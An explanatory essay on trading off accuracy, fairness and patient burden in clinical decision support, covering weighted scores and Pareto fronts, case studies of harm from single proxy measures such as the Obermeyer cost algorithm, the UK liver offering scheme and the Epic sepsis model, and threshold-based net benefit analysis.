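# Trading off accuracy, fairness and patient burden in clinical decision support

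## Clinical decisions with several aims: terms and a small example

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient a risk estimate, an alert, a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. A hospital may use it to warn nurses that a patient is deteriorating, and a general practice may use it to decide whom to invite for screening. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support is not a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

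A clinical decision rests partly on a judgement about what matters. It has several aims: to be right, to serve different groups of patients fairly, and to ask no more of patients than the benefit justifies. These aims conflict. Lowering an alert's trigger point catches more disease but also sends more healthy people for blood tests. Somebody has to decide how many extra blood tests one extra diagnosis is worth, and software that ranks patients or treatments has an answer built in, even if its designers never discussed the question.

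### Measuring the three aims

Accuracy has several components. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Calibration is how closely the software's risk estimates match the actual rate of the condition. If it assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 patients, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition.

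A model can do well on one component and badly on another. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use ADNEX as an example, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data from 894 women, the model gave a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour a higher estimate than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one 91% of the time. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave that figure unchanged, because the ranking would be the same, but the software would then advise against advanced surgery for women at extremely high risk. Van Calster and colleagues review 32 performance measures and warn against concluding from good ranking and good calibration that a model is fit to guide decisions, since neither property takes into account how much harm a mistake would do.

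According to *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, a fair model works about equally well for every kind of patient, and a person's age, gender or ethnic origin should distort neither its output nor the consequences of using it. The simplest measure is the difference in sensitivity between groups. For example, an overall sensitivity of 90% can consist of 96% in one group and 84% in another. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. All but two compare groups rather than individuals, and only 19 came with a definition meant for health care. Equal sensitivity across groups is among the most common criteria, but *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats the choice of criterion as a policy choice, since the trade-offs in critical-care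 triage differ from those in screening.

Patient burden includes the tests, visits, time, side effects, discomfort, worry and interruptions that care imposes on a patient. Researchers who study chronic illness use the term treatment burden, which *Adaptation and validation of the Treatment Burden Questionnaire (TBQ) in English* defines as the "work" of being a patient and its effect on quality of life. This work includes taking medicines, monitoring oneself, travelling to appointments and doing paperwork, and it can take a patient with a chronic condition two hours a day or more. Tran, Montori and colleagues (2012) built the original TBQ from a literature review and interviews, as described in *Development and description of measurement properties of an instrument*. Shorter tools followed, including a 13-item questionnaire for people with several conditions and the single question in *Validation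 of the Global Treatment Burden Question (GTBQ)*.

*Is My Patient Overwhelmed?* (2020) asked 2,413 French adults with chronic conditions whether they could keep investing the same time, energy and money in their health care for life, and 38% said no. By matching these answers to scores on a burden questionnaire, the study set a threshold of 59 points out of 150, above which a patient risks becoming overwhelmed. The respondents belonged to an online research cohort, had a median age of 48 and were mostly women, so the threshold may not apply to frail patients in their eighties.

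*Minimally Disruptive Medicine* (Leppin, Montori and Gionfriddo, 2015) describes a school of practice that pursues patients' own goals for life and health while imposing the smallest possible treatment burden on them. This description combines two aims and leaves open what to do when a patient can reach a goal only by taking on more burden.

Gupta, Eisenhauer and Booth (2022), in *The Time Toxicity of Cancer Treatment*, treated the time that cancer care takes as a harm of treatment, alongside its physical side effects. Oncologists usually measure this time in contact days, which are days on which the patient receives health care outside the home, however briefly. All other days are home days. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectories of Health Care Contact Days*, followed 5,785 people in Ontario from a diagnosis of stage IV non-small cell lung cancer to death. Median survival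 was 108 days, and the median number of contact days was 36, a third of that. Contact days are a crude measure because, as *Time Toxicity in Advanced Breast Cancer* points out, such counts usually give a day in hospital the same value as a short appointment and can miss the time that relatives spend.

Even if it is crude, the count can change how a treatment looks. In *Evaluating the Time Toxicity of Cancer Treatment in the CCTG CO.17 Trial*, Gupta, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a randomised trial of weekly cetuximab infusions in 572 patients with advanced colorectal cancer. Median survival was 6.1 months with the drug and 4.6 months with supportive care alone. But patients on the drug had a median of 28 contact days, compared with 10 for supportive care, and the difference in median home days (140 against 121) was not statistically significant. The results varied with the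 K-ras gene. Patients whose tumours had no K-ras mutation gained 54 home days at the median, while those with the mutation gained two and had about twice as many contact days.

### Four alert policies

Suppose a hospital is choosing among four policies for an alert that sends patients for follow-up. A policy is a rule for what to do in each patient state, and these four differ in when the alert fires. The figures are invented. "Gap" is the difference in sensitivity between two patient groups, in percentage points. The text below explains the scores in the last three columns.

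| Policy | Sensitivity (%) | Gap (points) | Follow-up visits per 1,000 patients | Score, a=0.2, b=0.1 | Score, a=1, b=0.5 | Score, a=1, b=1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12 | 300 | **84.6** | 63 | 33 |
| B | 86 | 5 | 220 | 82.8 | **70** | 48 |
| C | 85 | 6 | 240 | 81.4 | 67 | 43 |
| D | 75 | 4 | 120 | 73.0 | 65 | **53** |

Policy C can be discarded immediately because B finds more disease, has a narrower gap and requires fewer visits. B therefore dominates C. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every aim and strictly better on at least one, a standard definition that *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) states for policies in general. Discarding C does not require deciding whether missed disease matters more than wasted visits, but it assumes that the list of aims is complete. For example, if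 the list also included avoiding night-time disturbance and C's alerts woke fewer patients, B would no longer dominate C.

The options that nothing dominates form the Pareto front, here A, B and D. Moving from one of them to another always gives something up, and arithmetic alone cannot settle which is best. The common way to settle it is a weighted sum, which multiplies each aim by a number, its weight, and adds the results:

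score = sensitivity − a × gap − b × (visits ÷ 10)

A is best when a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, B when a = 1 and b = 0.5, and D when a = 1 and b = 1.5, and all three choices are coherent.

Weights are easier to judge as exchange rates, meaning how much of one aim a decision-maker would give up for one unit of another. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the condition, each extra percentage point of sensitivity finds one more patient. Finding that patient is worth 100 extra visits at b = 0.1, 20 at b = 0.5, and fewer than seven at b = 1.5. Nurses and patients can dispute a rate of 20 visits per case found more easily than a weight of 0.5.

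The size of a weight also depends on the units, since 0.5 per ten visits is the same as 0.05 per visit. Analysts who score medicines handle this by rescaling each criterion. *Estimating the value of medical treatments to patients* uses a model in which each criterion runs from 0 for the worst imaginable performance to 1 for the best, and its weight is the importance of moving from 0 to 1. Saying that side effects are "30% of the decision" therefore has no meaning until someone defines both ends of the side-effect scale.

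Small changes in weights can have no effect or a large one. If a stays at 1 and b rises from 0.5, B ranks first until b reaches 1, where D ties with it. Just above 1, D ranks first, and switching from B to D lowers sensitivity by 11 points and the number of visits by 100. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) write in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that engineers usually choose some weights, look at the resulting behaviour, and adjust the weights until it seems acceptable. They call this "a semi-blind manual process", and it also leaves engineers to make a decision about other people's priorities.

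If the two groups contain equal numbers of patients with the condition, A finds 96% of cases in one group and 84% in the other, while D finds 77% and 73%. D has the smaller gap, but even the group that A serves worse does better than either group does under D. A weight on the gap rewards only a smaller gap, not better care for the worse-off group.

A hospital that picks its alert on sensitivity alone is still using the same formula, with a and b both set to zero, and so it gets A. This choice implies that any number of extra visits is acceptable for a hundredth of a point of sensitivity. Taken literally, it makes the best alert one that fires for every patient, since that alert misses nobody. Choosing a single measure also implies weights for the real outcomes in the cetuximab trial. Judging the drug by survival gives a day in the infusion clinic the same weight as a day at home, while judging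 it by home days gives the clinic day no weight. Many patients would presumably put the clinic day somewhere in between, and *Characterizing and Addressing the Financial, Time, and Administrative Burdens of Cancer* notes that not all time in care is inherently negative.

### Options that no weights will select

A fifth invented policy, E, has a sensitivity of 80%, a gap of 5 points and 200 visits. No other policy dominates E, since B needs more visits and D has a lower sensitivity. But E does not rank first for any non-negative values of a and b.

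This is because a mixture of B and D beats E. Applying B to a random 80% of patients and D to the rest would find 83.8% of cases with 200 visits and a gap of at most 4.8 points. The mixture's score is an average of the scores of B and D, so B or D must score at least as high as the mixture, and therefore higher than E. On a graph, E sits in a dent in the front, behind the straight line from B to D. Weighted sums skip such dents, but they can reach every part of a convex front, which has none.

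Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, isolated this effect on a front that bulges towards higher costs along its whole length. The example has two costs, each between 0 and 1, with lower being better. The balanced compromise costs about 0.56 on both, so its weighted sum is about 0.56 whatever the weights w and 1 − w. The two extreme options, which cost 0 on one aim and 1 on the other, score w and 1 − w. One of these is always 0.5 or less, so an extreme option always scores better than the compromise. Frommann's run through 99 weightings returned only the ends of the curve. Minimising the largest weighted cost instead of the total reaches the middle. At equal weights, the compromise then scores about 0.28 and the extremes 0.5.

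If random assignment is acceptable, there is no reason to want an option like E, because a mixture of B and D beats it. Hayes and colleagues confirm that mixtures of the policies a weighted sum can find are then enough, but add that patients would probably object to having their medicines selected at random.

A hospital could also arrive at E by setting a constraint, a limit on one aim that must hold whatever is gained on the others. If the clinic has room for 200 follow-up visits per 1,000 patients, A, B and C are ruled out, and E finds more disease than D. Constraints are easy to state and check, but they reject even policies that narrowly miss the limit. This one rejects B for 20 visits too many, although B would find six more patients. Several limits together may rule out every policy. For example, no policy here has a sensitivity of at least 88% with no more than 250 visits. Engineers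 face the same difficulty, and *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) lists infeasible problems as the known weakness of the constraint method, alongside the weighted sum's failure to recover the whole front.

A strict priority order needs no exchange rates between aims. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the rule of finding the policies that do best on the first aim, then choosing from those the ones that do best on the second. If sensitivity comes first, the hospital chooses A, and the gap and the visits don't affect the choice because no other policy ties at 90%. If either of the other aims comes first, it chooses D. Exact ties are rare in clinical data, so the result of a strict order usually depends on the first aim alone. Allowing some slack gives the second aim more influence. If the hospital treats sensitivities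 within five points of the best as equal and then takes the narrowest gap, it chooses B.

The last approach is to present a set of acceptable options instead of a single winner. The hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 80% and no more than 250 visits, drop C because B dominates it, and let the clinical team choose between B and E. Roijers and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. A ward sister may not be able to give a value for b, but she can probably say whether finding six more patients is worth 20 more visits.

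## Harm from optimising a single measure

Choosing by a single measure gives every other aim a weight of zero, and health systems have done this for large numbers of patients. The measure is often a proxy, a quantity that is easy to record and stands in for the outcome that matters. Some of the proxies below were wrong from the start, while others tracked something real but left out a group of patients or a burden on them. The evidence of harm also varies. In one case, researchers traced the harm from the software's inputs to the patients it passed over, but in another, teams using the same insurer's records disagree about whether the policy harmed anyone.

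### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such commercial product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

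The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. The inputs did not include race, and the cost predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and work, patients' trust in doctors, and how doctors treat patients. Because less was spent on their care, Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

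Obermeyer and colleagues give two "corrected" figures for the share of Black patients selected, and the two measure different things. The first comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the gap and is not the output of a prediction model. For the second figure, they trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome to be predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

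| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs (%) | Share of all active chronic conditions (%) | Black patients in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

A developer could have defended any of the three as a measure of who would benefit. Switching from the first to the third reduces the costs captured by about a quarter and nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black.

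The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection at each level of risk score would have given 18.3%, and picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

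The study links the measure to the bias about as firmly as an observational study can, because the researchers had the inputs, the training target, the scores and data on the patients' later health. They did not measure how much sicker anyone became because they missed out on a place. In lawsuits filed since 2023, patients allege that large US insurers cut off payment for nursing care because coverage software had predicted a shorter stay than their doctors thought necessary. These allegations do not establish what the software was built to optimise or how often it was wrong.

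### Surrogate outcomes in two drug trials

This problem existed in medicine long before prediction software. The next two cases, which involved no software, are trials of drugs and treatment targets. A surrogate outcome is a measure, such as a laboratory value or a heart tracing, that researchers use to judge a treatment in place of how patients feel or how long they live.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled heart attack survivors with irregular extra heartbeats. Patients with these extra beats die more often, so doctors expected that suppressing the beats would save lives. The trial included only patients in whom the drugs suppressed the extra beats. More patients died among those assigned to encainide or flecainide than among those assigned to placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial early.

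The ACCORD trial tested whether people with type 2 diabetes at high risk of heart disease would do better with a near-normal blood glucose target than with the usual, looser one. The intensive treatment lowered glucose as intended, but it also led to more deaths than standard treatment, and the investigators stopped it early.

Both trials assigned treatment at random, so they give stronger evidence that the treatment caused the deaths than any of the software studies give that a score caused harm. ACCORD is harder to interpret than CAST because its intensive arm combined several drugs, and it is still unclear which part of the strategy was responsible. The care-management software relied on cost, which was a poor guide to who was ill. Both trials concern a different error. In CAST, extra heartbeats were a good guide to who would die, but removing them did not remove the danger. Similarly,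 software that recommended doses to reach ACCORD's lower glucose target would have looked excellent to anyone who checked only patients' glucose.

### Younger patients and donated livers

In March 2018 the United Kingdom began offering most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients, ranked nationally by a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states that the aims are to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and to reduce the number of people who die waiting for one. The score is a patient's estimated survival with the transplant minus their estimated survival without it.

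The score counts survival only over the first five years, which leaves out nearly everything a young person stands to gain from a transplant. As an invented example, suppose that a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 40 with one, and that a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. Over a lifetime, the younger patient gains 37 years and the older one 11. Over five years, though, the younger patient gains two years and the older one four, so the older patient comes first.

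Data from real patients show the same pattern. Among people assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, liver disease was equally severe in those aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over. The score's median prediction for survival after a transplant was almost the same in the two groups, at 1,573 and 1,599 days, because it only counts survival over about 1,826 days and few patients are expected to die in that time. Without a transplant, the median prediction was 861 days for the younger group and 263 for the older, so the older group's median benefit was nearly twice as large. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely while their disease was still too mild to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant, whereas many younger patients had to become severely ill first.

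Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they are. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* repeats a BBC report, based on NHS figures, that younger people wait 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. This raw average does not establish how many younger patients died or deteriorated because of the algorithm.

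The scheme also achieved some of its designers' aims. After it began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates evened out across ages, which is a kind of fairness. The longer-term results are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* of October 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of registering ranged from 6% to 12% across the years of the scheme, compared with 10% to 11% before it. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

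Officials have changed the score twice. In October 2022 they updated the estimates behind it, including the survival curves, and in May 2023 they set the factor for being a hospital inpatient to zero. The first change may have affected how much age counts, but neither lengthened the five-year window. A longer window would be difficult to implement because it would require forecasting survival over decades from records that follow most patients for much less time. The unequal priority follows directly from the formula and the predictions fed into it, but the number of deaths it has caused or prevented among younger patients is unknown.

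### False alarms from a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported the model's accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC), the same ranking measure as the 91% for the ovarian tumour model. An AUC does not measure how many alarms staff must answer.

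Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, excluding scores from after a clinician had intervened. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUC as 63%, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model still missed two-thirds of the cases, and that Epic disputed the study. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model after clinicians had failed to treat them in time, so the alerts added little to what staff already knew.

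Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version did better at every site and every threshold, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

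Even the better model raises many false alarms. Wong and colleagues set the alert at each site to catch 60% of cases. At that setting, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, or four to eight for every case at any time during the stay. The figures differ because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts, and an alert three days before sepsis begins counts as correct over the whole stay but false over 12 hours. The whole-stay figure is suited to deciding whether to put a patient on a watch list, while the 12-hour figure is closer to what a nurse faces when deciding whether to call a doctor that night.

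Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar split in 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, where the second version was running silently and without local tuning. At the patient level, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. Such a ratio is expected when a condition is uncommon. About 33 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and at a sensitivity of 62% the model finds 20 of them. It also wrongly flags 12.4% of the other 967, producing 120 false alerts. At the level of individual predictions, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for each true one.

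Hospitals often respond by muting repeat alerts for a few hours, which interrupts staff less but can delay the warning for a patient. In the study by Wong and colleagues, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false. In Boston, muting lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then mutes the warning closer to the event.

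Both studies measured the alarms directly but not their consequences, such as unneeded blood tests and antibiotics or a real warning that a tired nurse dismissed. Wong and colleagues also did not design their study to detect an effect on deaths. The burden on staff is therefore well documented, and harm to patients is a reasonable inference from it.

### Penalties for readmission

An institution can also pursue a single measure without software, when a payer ties money to it. In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program for Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that covers mainly people aged 65 and over. From October 2012 the program fined hospitals whose heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia patients returned within 30 days more often than the national average. Readmission is a burden on patients and sometimes a sign of poor care, but it can also be the right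 treatment. In 2016 a hospital could lose up to 3% of its Medicare payments for excess readmissions but only 0.2% for excess deaths, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Differences in hospitals' short-term heart failure mortality persist to 5 years*.

Penalising hospitals for readmissions raised the fear that they would turn away people who needed a bed. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* studied 115,245 heart failure patients, comparing the years before the programme with the penalty years. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, it found that readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. This seemed to confirm the fear, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether deaths would have risen anyway.

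Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, compared the change in death rates under the programme with the change before it. They divided 8.3 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015 into four periods of 30 months. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first and second periods, both before the programme. It rose by another 0.49 points after the programme was announced and a further 0.52 after fines for excess readmissions began. Pneumonia deaths also rose faster than before, while heart attack deaths fell after the announcement. Most of the extra deaths were among patients who had not been readmitted, which is consistent with the concern that hospitals were turning away patients who needed a bed.

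Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) used similar Medicare records in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* and reached the opposite conclusion. They checked whether the trend in monthly death rates changed when the programme was announced and when the fines began. Readmissions turned sharply downwards in 2010. The trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly at either date for any of the three conditions. Heart failure deaths had started to rise in 2007, three years before the programme existed.

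Both results can come from the same trend. Suppose deaths were flat until the autumn of 2007 and then rose by one unit every month, and the programme had no effect. The averages for the four 30-month periods would be about 0, 15, 45 and 75 units. The increases between periods would be 15, 30 and 30, so the rise in deaths would seem to speed up just as the programme arrived. The heart failure figures of 0.27, 0.49 and 0.52 closely follow this pattern. The pneumonia figures of 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 don't fit it, so a steady rise from 2007 cannot explain them.

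The rise in pneumonia deaths after discharge may have another explanation. If patients go home sooner, some who would have died in hospital die at home, so deaths after discharge rise even though no more people die. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths for any of the three conditions when they counted 45 days from admission instead of 30 days from discharge. Khera and colleagues' unadjusted figures for pneumonia also fit this explanation. Between 2006 and 2014, deaths in hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0% and deaths after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%, while the combined rate stayed at about 13.2%. For heart failure, however, the combined rate rose from 12.7% to 13.6%.

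MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, concluded that the programme had reduced readmissions without raising mortality. It found that mortality, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell for every condition between 2010 and 2017. That adjustment is open to question because hospitals began recording more diagnoses per patient, which makes patients look sicker on paper. MedPAC accepts that this explains part of the fall in adjusted mortality. But it also notes that admissions per person fell by 9.1% for heart failure and 21.9% for pneumonia, so the people still admitted probably were sicker.

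Two other comparisons help to separate the effect of the fines from other changes. In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, the economist Atul Gupta (2021) used differences in how much hospitals stood to lose. He attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalty and finds that it reduced heart attack deaths. AJMC's *Hospital readmissions for heart failure drop, mortality does not among veterans* reports that heart failure readmissions also fell between 2007 and 2017 at hospitals for military veterans, which faced no such fines, without a similar fall in deaths. On balance, the evidence that the fines killed patients is weak. Doubt remains about heart failure, because deaths among those patients did rise and the best-designed comparison concerns heart attacks.

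### When a second aim would not have helped

Cost, extra heartbeats, five-year survival, AUC and readmission are each easy to measure and related to what patients need. In several of these cases, adding a second aim to the score would not have prevented the harm.

Adding a fairness aim to the care-management software would have achieved little if its designers had defined fairness in terms of cost. The software already predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so it would have passed an audit on that basis. The researchers found the bias only when they examined diagnoses and blood tests. In CAST, also aiming for fewer side effects or clinic visits could have left the drugs looking good. Detecting the harm required counting deaths among randomly assigned patients.

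The liver scheme had two aims from the start, and it handles younger patients as it does because of how it measures one of them. Its benefit score leaves out many of the extra years of a younger patient's life. NHS Blood and Transplant could add equal access by age as a third aim, but that would treat those years as a concession to fairness that reduces benefit, rather than as part of the benefit.

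A penalty on false alarms would be useful for the sepsis alert because hospitals would have to state how many false alarms they will accept for each case found. But with a given model, the penalty can only move the threshold, and a higher threshold misses more patients. The second version of the model reduced both false alarms and missed patients, so it dominates the first on these two aims, in the sense used for the four alert policies. A hospital that kept the first version could not have gained as much by changing the weights.

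Hospital payment already penalised deaths as well as readmissions, but the maximum fine for deaths was one-fifteenth as large. MedPAC considers the readmission incentive too large and has recommended a new programme. In the version it modelled, readmissions, mortality and patient experience carry equal financial weight. If Khera and colleagues are right, the change would prevent few of the deaths that the original penalties were feared to have caused, but it would still remove a reward for keeping a dying patient out of hospital.

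## Putting a price on diagnostic errors: thresholds, net benefit and reward tables

The number of false alarms a hospital will accept for each case found determines how high a patient's risk must be before staff act. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gave doctors a way to calculate this threshold.

### From harm and benefit to a threshold

Suppose a doctor can treat a patient or not, and no further test is available. The patient is either sick or healthy, so there are four possible results. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the calculation by giving each result a utility, a number for how good it is. The benefit B is what treatment adds for a sick patient, and the harm H is what it takes from a healthy one:

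B = utility (sick, treated) − utility (sick, untreated)

H = utility (healthy, untreated) − utility (healthy, treated)

If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)H. The two are equal at the threshold probability:

p* = H / (H + B)

Treatment does more good than harm only when the probability of disease is above p*. If treating a sick patient does nine times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, p* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The odds at the threshold, p*/(1 − p*), equal H/B, which is 1 to 9 here. The threshold therefore sets how many unnecessary treatments a doctor will accept for each necessary one, which is up to nine at a threshold of 10%.

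Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of those who take it. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, H is 0.01 and B is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the threshold is again 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues weight the harm by the patient's values. Someone who thinks the side effect is twice as bad as a heart attack would take the drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks only if their heart attack risk were above 20%.

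Pauker and Kassirer also considered testing as a third option, which requires two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first in between. A riskier or less reliable test narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile.

### Net benefit

The threshold also gives a price for a model's mistakes. Net benefit counts true positives (TP) and subtracts false positives (FP) at that price, per patient:

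net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*)

*Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces the net benefit formula to Peirce in 1884. Suppose a yes-or-no test flags 60 sick and 180 healthy people among 1,000 patients. With p* at 10%, its net benefit is 0.06 − 0.18/9 = 0.04. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so the test is worth as much as one that finds 40 sick patients per 1,000 and flags no healthy ones.

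This figure is useful when compared with the net benefit of treating everyone and with that of treating nobody, which is always zero. The table assumes that 100 of the 1,000 patients are sick.

| Threshold probability | False positives accepted per true positive | Net benefit of the test | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.051 | **0.053** |
| 10% | 9 | **0.040** | 0 |
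| 20% | 4 | **0.015** | −0.125 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.017 | −0.286 |

At a threshold of 5%, treating everyone is slightly better than using the test, because the test misses 40 sick patients and a doctor with this threshold cares little about false positives. A doctor with a threshold of 25% accepts up to three false positives for every true positive. The test produces false positives at that ratio, so it does net harm at any higher threshold.

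Measured by accuracy, the test does worse than a rule that flags nobody. The test classifies 780 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while the rule classifies 900 correctly but finds no disease. Accuracy weights a missed case and a false alarm equally, which fits a threshold of 50%. Another common method is to choose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, but Van Calster and colleagues point out that this assumes the right threshold equals the prevalence of the disease.

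In the ovarian tumour data, the usual threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% risk of malignancy. At that threshold, the ADNEX model flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have a net benefit of 0.43. Because a 10% threshold weighs one missed cancer the same as nine unnecessary operations, this small difference is equivalent to sparing about 13 in every 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing another cancer.

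The threshold only works as intended if the model's risk estimates are accurate. ADNEX underestimated risk in these women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues instead counted a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm and searched for the cut-off that minimised the weighted total of both errors, they arrived at an estimated risk of 6%.

### Decision curves and what they leave out

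Vickers and Elkin proposed plotting net benefit against the threshold probability in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their method needs only the data used to test a model, whereas a full decision analysis usually needs more information. The table above gives a decision curve in numbers, simplified by assuming that the test flags the same people at every threshold. A model that estimates risk flags fewer people as the threshold rises.

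The curve covers a range of thresholds because people differ in how they value the outcomes. In Vickers and colleagues' prostate biopsy example, a man with young children may want any dangerous cancer found, while a doctor treating an older man may doubt that early detection would help him. They plot thresholds only up to 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. In their hypothetical data, the prediction model beats the alternatives at every threshold above 2% or 3%, so people whose thresholds fall in the plausible range can all use it without agreeing on a number. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model did better than both default strategies throughout that range. If two models' curves cross within the range, the choice between them depends on whose threshold is used.

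A standard decision curve leaves out the burden of obtaining the prediction. A model that uses age and a past blood result adds no burden for the patient, but another may need an invasive procedure. Vickers and colleagues describe a correction in which a clinician states how many patients they would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 50, the analyst subtracts 1/50, or 0.02, from the net benefit, which halves the 0.04 net benefit of the invented test above. The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works, so a clinic with a less effective treatment should not copy another clinic's threshold. Averaging over all patients can also hide that a model helps one group and harms another.

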